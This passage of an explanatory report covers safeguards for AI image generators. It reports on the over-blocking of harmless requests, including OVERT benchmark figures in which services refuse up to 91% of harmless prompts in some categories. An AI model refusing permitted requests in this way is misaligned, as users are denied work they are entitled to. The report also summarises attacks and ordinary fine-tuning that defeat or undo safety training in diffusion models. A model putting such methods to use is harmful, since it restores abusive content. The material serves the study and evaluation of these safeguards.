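General moderation classifiers cover more subjects. OpenAI's free moderation model accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). But its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

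### Known and new abuse images

Perceptual hashing is the most reliable way to recognise a known abuse image. A program reduces the image to a short code, called a hash, that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file. It then compares the hash with a list of hashes of confirmed CSAM. PDQ, Meta's hashing tool, produces a 256-bit hash. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, while those of an original and a resized copy might differ in only five. The operator chooses the largest number of differing bits, called the distance, that counts as a match. Some services, including the moderation company Hive, return the distance with the match so that a reviewer can see how close it was, as Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains.

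A company needs a hashing program and a list of hashes, which often come from different organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline, offers lists of hashes of known material, including one for AI-generated CSAM. A generator's output is nearly always new, so it rarely matches a listed hash. Hash matching therefore protects an image service mainly against uploads of known material, and the service needs a classifier to detect new abuse images.

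Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market, and most platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use name either Google's or the one from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. In September 2025, OpenAI was running Thorn's classifier on uploads alongside hash matching, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation*.

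In November 2026, OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier, trained and evaluated with NCMEC's help, and offered it free to vetted organisations. A separate signal indicates whether a flagged image may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive (invented figures), the new one would flag 520 and still find 200, so reviewers would look at 480 fewer harmless images. The abusive share would rise from 20% to 38%, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that it roughly doubled.

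Three early partners reported results too, but each measured something different:

- fal, which hosts image generators, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is the classifier's precision at a strict threshold.
- SafetyKit said the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one kind of material.
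- invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier is the first for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the launch. The card reports weaker results for images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

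The card also reports results by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed for the other groups. The cause is unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues note that American racial categories are a poor measure of what a child looks like, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police database, may perform quite differently.

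They also say that no other developer of these classifiers publishes such a card, so outsiders can't tell whether Google's or Thorn's classifier has the same gap. Without figures for the alternatives, it would be a mistake for a company to avoid a tool because it is the only one with a documented bias. Doing so would also discourage other developers from publishing their own figures.

**From test set to real traffic.** ROOST also highlights the card's warning that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in use. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. If half of the test images are abusive, over 99% of its flags are correct. If only one in 10,000 uploads is abusive, fewer than 8% are correct, because there are far more harmless images to flag wrongly. People therefore still need to review the flags, and OpenAI offers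 the classifier only to organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

### Models that apply a written policy

Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool, reads a written policy along with the content, as the policy-based prompt checks do, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the tool by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgments.

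OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the tool evaluates generated images step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. The "safety reasoning model" that monitors inputs and outputs in ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 is probably a later version of the same tool.

OpenAI has published accuracy figures for Safety Reasoner only on text. In one test, models had to apply several policies to each text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). These scores look low partly because the test is so strict. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten, a model that was right 94% of the time on each, with independent errors, would be right on all ten only 54%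 of the time. On two older, easier public test sets, the two models scored within three points of each other.

The same report says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than reasoning from a policy, especially on complex risks. That may be one reason OpenAI built a dedicated classifier for CSAM. The open models OpenAI released from this work, gpt-oss-safeguard, accept only text, so other companies can't use them to check images.

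In some areas, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI saves computing by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. These classifiers have to be very sensitive because Safety Reasoner never examines what they miss. If a classifier catches 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, the two together catch only 85.5%. When each check can block an image on its own, two checks catch more together than either does alone. With the same figures and independent errors, 0.5% of violations get past both.

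### What two layers caught in ChatGPT Images 2.0

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how much two seemingly independent checks add to each other. The prompt layer checks the request, and the image layer checks the pictures. OpenAI generated images from prompts written to break its rules, used an automated grader to pick out the violating images, and then determined which of these each layer would have caught. It reports each layer's total, and the overlaps can be calculated by subtraction.

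| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |
| Expected for neither if the layers fail independently | 20 | 56 |

In instant mode, the image layer alone caught 598 of the 685 violating images (87.3%) and the prompt layer alone caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%). Without the prompt layer, 87 violating images would have reached users instead of 27, and without the image layer, 156 would have.

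The last row of the table assumes that missing a violation in the prompt tells us nothing about whether the image layer will miss it too. The image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%, so the expected number that both would miss is

685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

The actual number was 27. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. Some violations therefore seem hard for both layers, perhaps because they depend on an insult or a face that neither recognises. The evidence is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 images and the actual number was 58, so there is no sign of shared failures.

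This is a good result for layered checks, but both the grader and the image layer are OpenAI models that apply OpenAI's policies. If both miss the same harmful image, it never enters the count of 685, and the measured recall is too high. Human graders could check for this by reviewing a sample of the 2,427 images that the grader judged acceptable. The table also doesn't show how many of those images the two layers would have blocked.

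### Why lower recall can give the same final rate

The two layers caught 96.1% of the violating images in instant mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. Users would still have seen violating images at almost the same rate in both, because thinking mode produced far fewer of them to begin with:

share of attempts that show a violating image = share that produce one × share the layers miss

- Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
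- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

Recall probably fell because the remaining violations are harder to catch, not because the checks got worse. Thinking mode rewrites unsafe requests into safe ones, and it presumably recognises blatant requests most easily. The checks would have caught those too, so they catch a smaller share of the subtler violations that remain.

Per 1,000 attempts, instant mode produced 220 violating images, and the checks missed 8.7 of them. Thinking mode produced only 67, but the checks still missed 8.4. If those 67 had been a random selection of the 220, the checks would have missed about 2.6. Almost every violation that thinking mode prevented was therefore one that the checks would have stopped anyway.

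The prompt layer's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, a much larger drop than the image layer's. Subtler requests could explain this too. Or thinking mode may send the generator a longer, rewritten prompt, in which the violation is harder to see. OpenAI doesn't say which version of the prompt the layer checked.

At a rate of 0.87%, 80 independent attempts would still have about a 50% chance of producing at least one violating image, so a provider also has to restrict accounts. OpenAI suspends some accounts after repeated biological misuse, and since November 2026, people who try to find CSAM through ChatGPT get a warning and lose access for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports.

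### ChatGPT Images 2.5 by category

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI published results by category but no longer gave separate results for the two layers. The release has two models, Sunburst and Flare. The table gives Sunburst's results and, in the last column, the share of unsafe images that Images 2.0 would have shown for the same prompts.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
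|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
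| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

Protection against sexual images depends almost entirely on blocking. If the checks failed, most sexual prompts might produce a violating image. Most hateful prompts produce an image that the automated evaluation rates as safe, possibly because the model toned the picture down or left out the hateful part. But automatic judges are much worse at recognising hate than nudity, so the evaluation may have missed some hateful images, which makes the sexual result easier to trust.

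The table also shows that the system was weaker against wrongdoing. Among the prompts that didn't end in a safe image, it blocked only 78% in that category, compared with over 99% in the sexual category and about 95% overall. These percentages only roughly measure recall, because the system may block some requests that would have led to a harmless picture. The low figure for wrongdoing fits OpenAI's biology test, which suggested that useful instructions for a crime can look like any other diagram.

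Many of the percentages represent very few images. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts per category, but the figures for extremism are consistent with a test of 39 prompts, in which one image is 2.56%. The figures for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with one unsafe image for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0. For wrongdoing, the apparent increase from 2.45% to 2.86% would be one more unsafe image out of 245.

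Overall, the share of prompts that ended with an unsafe image on the screen fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. OpenAI found neither change statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts by counting only the prompts where their results differ. As an invented example, suppose 30 prompts got past only the old system and 18 got past only the new one. If the two systems were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in nine. The improvement may be real, but this test was too small to confirm it.

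The two other significant changes were a rise in the share of safe images, from 75.2% to 77.0%, and a fall in the share of blocked requests, from 23.1% to 21.9%. In the hate category, blocking fell by five points while the share of unsafe images shown stayed at 0.36%. The best-supported improvement in Images 2.5 is therefore that more people got a picture with no measurable loss of safety. OpenAI didn't correct for running many comparisons, so one or two of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

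Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 0.87% of the prompts in April's test and 1.64% in September's. OpenAI may have used harder prompts or a stricter evaluation in September, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. Comparing Images 2.5 with the April figure would wrongly suggest that it was less safe than Images 2.0.

### Images 2.6 and other companies' generators

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and lists a system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The new version can also produce GIFs, so an output check now has to consider the frames as a sequence. A movement can be sexual or threatening even if each frame would pass the check on its own.

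People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 1,000 resembled OpenAI's test prompts (an invented share), Sunburst's rate of 1.09% would mean that users see about 44,000 unsafe images each week.

Other large providers don't appear to publish a comparable breakdown of what their checks catch, so the closest evidence comes from outsiders. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a public set of risky prompts. Nano Banana Pro produced safe results 52% of the time and Seedream 4.5 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

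These figures can't be set against OpenAI's 99%, because OpenAI used its own prompts and graded the results against its own policies.

XSafeAI also found that Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a risky prompt without comment and generate a milder image. Seedream relies on blocking, and when a request gets past its filters, the image is often highly toxic.

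## Does learned safety hold outside the training data?

When someone runs an open model without its filters, only the safety changes to the weights remain. Those changes come from a limited set of examples, so they have to carry over to requests the examples didn't cover. Researchers test this with new prompts, kinds of harm missing from the training data, and prompts designed to defeat the training. They also test whether the changes still work after the model is fine-tuned again. Published methods do fairly well on new prompts and new kinds of harm, but many fail after fine-tuning.

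### New prompts

Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on captions generated by a language model, each naming a harmful concept. They tested it on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, two sets of human-written prompts that they did not use for training. The table gives the inappropriate probability (IP) before and after safety training.

| Model | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.36 → 0.11 | 0.52 → 0.16 |
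| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.35 → 0.12 | 0.55 → 0.17 |
| SDXL | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.47 → 0.11 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the IP fell by 69% on both I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, compared with 86% on held-out prompts from AlignGuard's own collection. False alarms probably make this difference look smaller than it is, because the detectors flag about 6% of pictures generated from everyday captions. If we roughly correct for this by subtracting 0.06 from every IP figure, about 2% of the unsafe pictures remain on AlignGuard's held-out prompts, 17% on I2P and 22% on Unsafe Diffusion.

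The erasure method ESD-u was given only the names of the seven categories, so it had no captions to depend on. Its IP was similar on all three prompt sets, at 0.22 on AlignGuard's own prompts, 0.25 on I2P and 0.21 on Unsafe Diffusion. AlignGuard did better on all three, but its lead shrank to 0.05 on Unsafe Diffusion.

### New kinds of harm

Liu and colleagues tested each of AlignGuard's seven category LoRAs on all seven categories. The LoRA trained on hate alone lowered the average IP from 0.51 to 0.14. Across all seven LoRAs, the average IP was 0.16 on the category each was trained on and 0.19 on the other six, so training on one category gave most of the same benefit on the others.

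This could mean that the model learned a general notion of harm, or only the visual features that the categories share. Liu and colleagues favour shared features, and add that hateful prompts may include sexual slurs. But shared features such as blood and skin can't easily explain every result. The LoRA trained on sexual content lowered the IP for illegal activity from 0.44 to 0.19, although pictures of theft or fraud rarely show much blood or skin.

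The preferred pictures may explain more of this transfer, because the safe captions had to be very positive. Every LoRA may have learned to move grim scenes towards similar cheerful ones, which the detectors seldom flag. Steering without training uses no such pictures, and it transferred less well in tests by Xiang and colleagues, where steering away from hate alone didn't reduce sexual images.

These explanations predict different results for harmful images that look ordinary, such as a neat diagram for making a toxin or a hateful combination of harmless objects. Safety training should help prevent such images if the model learned a general notion of harm, but would do little if its effect comes from visual features the harm categories share, such as blood and skin, or from a habit of drawing cheerful scenes. Results on the seven categories can't show which explanation is right, because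 the same two detectors judge all of them mostly by how the picture looks.

### Prompts designed to defeat the training

Liu and colleagues also ran four published attack methods, which search for innocent-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. The IP ranged across attacks from 0.43 to 0.67 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.21 to 0.43 for ESD-u, and from 0.07 to 0.12 for AlignGuard. This is a large improvement, but the attacks started from AlignGuard's own test prompts, so its training had covered the subjects.

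Park and colleagues tested DUO, their preference-trained model, against an attack that uses the model's own weights. Of the methods they compared, DUO had the best trade-off between resisting the attack and preserving harmless images.

A model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist another. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used classifiers to check whether the concept came back. The table gives the share of pictures in which the erased concept appeared, and how often the classifiers recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

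| Method | Ordinary prompts | Attack A | Attack B | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

A developer who tried only attack A would have considered RECE robust. STEREO, which searches for successful attacks during training, and gradient ascent, which directly makes the model worse at drawing the concept, resisted both attacks. These two methods also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other concepts.

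Tests cover only published attacks, but a safeguard has to withstand the best attack anyone will find. Developers can tune a method until the published attacks fail, and an attacker can then study the finished method for weaknesses. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that safety-trained models remain vulnerable both to fixed attacks and to attacks that adapt to the defence. The results also depend on access, because outsiders can use attacks that need the model's weights against open models but not against closed services.

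### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

People often fine-tune open models to add a drawing style, a product or a pet. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this unintentionally undoes erasure. They removed 100 celebrities, three kinds of object or several kinds of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on other material. After erasing celebrities, for example, they trained it on randomly chosen pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often the removed content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

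| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

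With ESD, EraseDiff and SHS, most of the removed content came back. UCE held up best, but although its result on unsafe content was stable, it had removed little of that content in the first place. Its rate of inappropriate pictures was 64.9%, on prompts with at least a 70% chance of producing one. MACE kept unsafe content mostly suppressed, but in a test with ten erased celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to start bringing them back.

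Some models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to a prompt for an aeroplane. Someone who fine-tunes a model could therefore get erased content without asking for it.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, used training pictures that could hardly be more harmless. They applied ESD to remove nudity and other explicit content, then fine-tuned the model on up to 848 pictures of Pokémon. The result depended on how they had trained it:

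- With full training both times, the share of unsafe images rose from 9.2% to 13.6%.
- With full safety training followed by a Pokémon LoRA, it fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%.
- With a LoRA both times, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%.

The model that started out safest therefore ended up the least safe. Kim and colleagues suspect that the LoRA had removed the content more aggressively, so fine-tuning could undo more of that removal. SDD, another aggressive method, produced up to 70% unsafe images after fine-tuning on the larger Pokémon sets.

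In *Erased but Recoverable*, the newest of these studies, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes. They removed guns from Stable Diffusion, then used three common customisation methods to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. On the simplest measure, ESD's failure rate rose from 0.02 to between 0.06 and 0.24, and UCE's rose from 0.08 to at most 0.14. Under one attack, ESD's failure rate rose more, from 0.20 to between 0.46 and 0.60. Most of the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, too few for small differences to mean much.

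These studies mostly tested concept erasure. Preference-trained models might be just as fragile, since preference training also makes only modest changes to the weights of a model that could already generate the harmful content.

### Training that anticipates later changes

The simplest remedy, from Kim and colleagues, is to keep the safety training in a separate LoRA, detach it before fine-tuning the model, and reattach it afterwards. The fine-tuning then can't weaken the safety LoRA. In their tests this preserved safety better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it only works if users want the safeguard and remember to reattach it.

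ResAlign builds the resistance into the weights instead. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that leading methods could return almost to their original harmfulness after training on entirely harmless data. Their method therefore simulates fine-tuning during the safety training and penalises any harm that comes back:

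L = H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. H measures harmfulness, R measures damage to harmless pictures, and α and β set the balance between the terms. With β = 1, the two H(θ) terms cancel, so the only harmfulness that counts in training is the harmfulness after simulated fine-tuning. In an invented example, one version of a model has a harmfulness of 0.10 now and 0.50 after fine-tuning, while another has 0.15 now and 0.20 after. Ordinary safety training rates the first as better, but ResAlign with β = 1 rates the second as better.

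Calculating θ′ exactly would mean tracing every step of the simulated training, so ResAlign approximates it as the point that fits the new data well while staying close to θ. ResAlign also varies the data and training methods so that the protection doesn't depend on any one combination of them. In the gun test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, ResAlign's failure rate rose from 0.04 to at most 0.08. But under the attack that had done the most damage to ESD, it rose from 0.36 to 0.56 after one of the three customisation methods.

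Li, Xiong and colleagues propose SHACE, which works on attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. SHACE finds the 30 heads that change least during ordinary fine-tuning, leaves them unchanged, and applies the erasure to the others. Its failure rate on guns rose from 0.00 to 0.06, versus 0.34 when the team protected no heads.

The paper's own comparison casts doubt on the explanation, because protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, kept the rate at 0.04. Choosing the stable heads helped under attack, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. For persistence, protecting some set of heads seems to matter more than choosing the stable ones.

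Deliberate retraining is harder to stop. Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful images largely restored what safety training had removed. Gao et al. (2025), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, try to deter this by linking the removed concept to related harmless ones, so that relearning it breaks the harmless concepts too. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and other weight-editing methods cannot generally guarantee protection against someone who trains the model on the removed concept.

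### Suppressed or deleted?

The leading explanation for these results is that safety training suppresses an ability without deleting it. The model still has what it needs to draw a nude, but a prompt for one no longer produces it. A small change to the weights can then restore the link between prompt and image, which takes much less training than learning to draw nudes from scratch.

The Pokémon experiment supports this, because nudity came back early in fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the Pokémon style, although the training pictures contained no nudity. Something similar happened with FLUX.1 [dev], an open model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024. When the prompt asked for an artist's signature, the model drew one in 3% of its pictures before fine-tuning on Pokémon and in 25% afterwards. The Pokémon pictures had no signatures, so the model must already have been able to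 draw them. Kim and colleagues also saw more undressed figures from FLUX.1 [dev] after 1,500 steps.

To see what each LoRA had learned, they then subtracted it from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Subtracting the safety LoRA produced more nudity, as expected. Subtracting the Pokémon LoRA produced less, even with prompts for nudity, so the Pokémon LoRA had apparently learned the reverse of the safety training along with the Pokémon style.

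Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for suppressed concepts without further training by adding internal signals from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to edited versions of the same model. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of the pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% for random signals of the same strength. Many objects also returned, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not.

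That last result is evidence against suppression as a general rule, although a different signal might have recovered them. The positive results are also open to question because, as Shi and colleagues warn, the added signals came from a model that could still draw nudes and may have supplied some of the missing information.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found clearer signs that some methods do delete something. They ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the edited model. Classifiers recognised the erased concept in 42.7% of the pictures when the model had been edited with UCE, and in 1.1% when it had been edited with gradient ascent. UCE seems to steer the model away from a concept it can still draw, while gradient ascent seems to damage its ability to draw the concept, along with many of its other abilities.

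Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why fine-tuning could disturb even a complete erasure. In a simplified, linear diffusion model, they show that

size of the gradient in the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − αₜ) × √γ

Here αₜ is lower when the picture contains more noise, and γ measures how much the new training data overlaps with the erased directions. If αₜ is 0.75 and γ is only 0.04, the gradient that drives the weight changes is at least 0.2. The change to the weights also has a minimum size, which is larger if the new training pictures vary little in the erased directions. These lower bounds disappear only if γ = 0, and some overlap is likely in a large model. The result shows that the erased part of the model will change, but not that it will change back. It therefore can't explain by itself why training on Pokémon pictures brings back nudity in particular, whereas suppression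 can.

The evidence better supports the view that the most common erasure methods suppress nudity rather than delete it from the model. Results from gradient ascent suggest that deletion is possible, but that it degrades harmless images more than most developers would accept.

### What open-weight developers build in

This makes the developer's work before release especially important. Black Forest Labs says it filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data for FLUX.2, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation on the CSAM. It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress CSAM and intimate images of real people, from both text prompts and uploaded photographs.

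The company hired Cinder, a trust and safety firm, to test the five FLUX.2 models and several rival open models with about 3,800 prompts. Human reviewers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as the other popular open models. Safety fine-tuning had cut their failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The small [klein] models, which more people are likely to run at home, failed least often.

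This test covers uploaded photographs, which most academic work leaves out. But Black Forest Labs paid for it and published only relative rates. A tenfold difference could therefore mean 5% against 0.5% or 50% against 5%. The test also didn't cover later fine-tuning, and results for FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier model in the same family, show that harmless retraining could weaken its safety.

Outsiders can't check the data filtering either. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* says only that the company takes steps to filter harmful and illegal content, and the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources or training code for FLUX.2. FLUX.3 came out in July 2026, according to AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), so the Cinder results no longer cover the company's newest model.

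*HOSE* (2026) notes that Stability AI also filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the later Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version against five open generators built on language models, all with external safeguards off. On 30 long, descriptive prompts, the two Stable Diffusion models produced unsafe images 28% and 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 61% for the other five.

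A low rate of unsafe pictures is weak evidence that safety training worked if the model often fails to produce a recognisable picture. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts from the forum 4chan, full of slang and complicated wording, and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned garbled pictures or stray text for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The highest rate among the other five models was 5.5%. The automatic judge counted nearly all the garbled pictures as safe. If 80% of a model's pictures were garbled and, hypothetically, 10% were unsafe, half of its recognisable pictures would be unsafe.

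The results are different for prompts that the model understands. In the October 2026 assessment, which used rewritten news captions and human judges, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the highest rate of gore among five open models.

### Other languages

Leng and colleagues also translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese. Both Stable Diffusion models then scored 0% for unsafe images, but only because they didn't understand the prompts and drew garbled or unrelated pictures. Janus and VILA-U, two of the generators built on language models, still produced unsafe images 18% and 24% of the time.

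AlignGuard's training captions and test prompts are in English, so its results can't show whether its safety carries over to Chinese. That probably depends on which part of the model was trained. Training that makes the image network worse at drawing nudity should help in any language, while a retrained text encoder may redirect an English prompt but miss its translation. A fair test would compare the same model before and after safety training in each language, and include harmless prompts to check that the model can follow prompts in that language.

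## Over-blocking and lost quality on harmless prompts

Safety measures can fail people with harmless requests in two ways. A filter may block the request or withhold the picture (over-blocking), or a retrained model may produce a less accurate picture. Users usually notice when they get no picture, but they may mistake a missing detail for an ordinary model error.

### How a small error rate becomes millions of refusals

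OpenAI reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. Suppose that each image comes from one request, that one request in 1,000 violates policy, and that the checks catch 96% of violations and wrongly block 1% of harmless requests. The 96% matches OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode, which used prompts written to produce violations, so the share caught in ordinary use may differ. The other two rates are assumptions.

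| | Requests per week | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 4 million | 3.84 million | 0.16 million |
| Harmless | 3,996 million | 40 million | 3,956 million |

The checks block about 40 million harmless images a week, and only about 9% of all blocks are correct. If v is the share of requests that violate policy, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = v·r / (v·r + (1 − v)·f)

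Raising recall to 100% would barely change the share of blocked images that are harmful, which is 9%. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49% and avoid blocking 36 million harmless images a week. At the assumed rates, a provider also couldn't reasonably suspend an account after a single block, because most of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong.

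The best published indication of the real false positive rate is OpenAI's March 2025 test of 4o image generation on prompts meant to reflect real use. With every safeguard on, OpenAI's automatic grader counted 0.7% of the results as wrongful refusals. At today's volume, that rate would mean about 28 million wrongful refusals a week. But OpenAI drew the prompts from its safety categories, and 6.8% of the results were unsafe, so the test probably contained far more sensitive requests than ordinary traffic. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give an over-refusal rate, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI's newer systems refuse fewer harmless requests.

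### Benchmarks of over-refusal

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure how often image services refuse prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They made it in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned harmless questions from a chatbot test set into image prompts. It wrote the prompts about violence and discrimination from scratch, because the existing questions were too mild or too absurd to cause refusals.
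2. Gemini removed any prompt that it judged harmful. People checked a sample and agreed that more than 92% of the remaining prompts in every category were harmless.
3. The team removed near-duplicates.
4. It kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

This left 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. Gemini also wrote harmful versions of some of them, adding 1,785 prompts. The table shows how often four systems refused the harmless ones, based on 200 prompts per category, or 100 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. FLUX1.1 Pro ran at its strictest safety setting.

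| Category of harmless prompt | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, developer interface | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% |
| Public information about organisations | 17.5% | 22.0% | 91.0% | 3.0% |
| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
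| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5% | 20.0% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% |
| Average | 29.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% |

The two DALL·E columns show how much the operator's policy affects both safety and over-blocking. ChatGPT responded safely to 82.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 67.4% for the developer interface, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both had the same filters but that ChatGPT applied stricter rules for a broad public.

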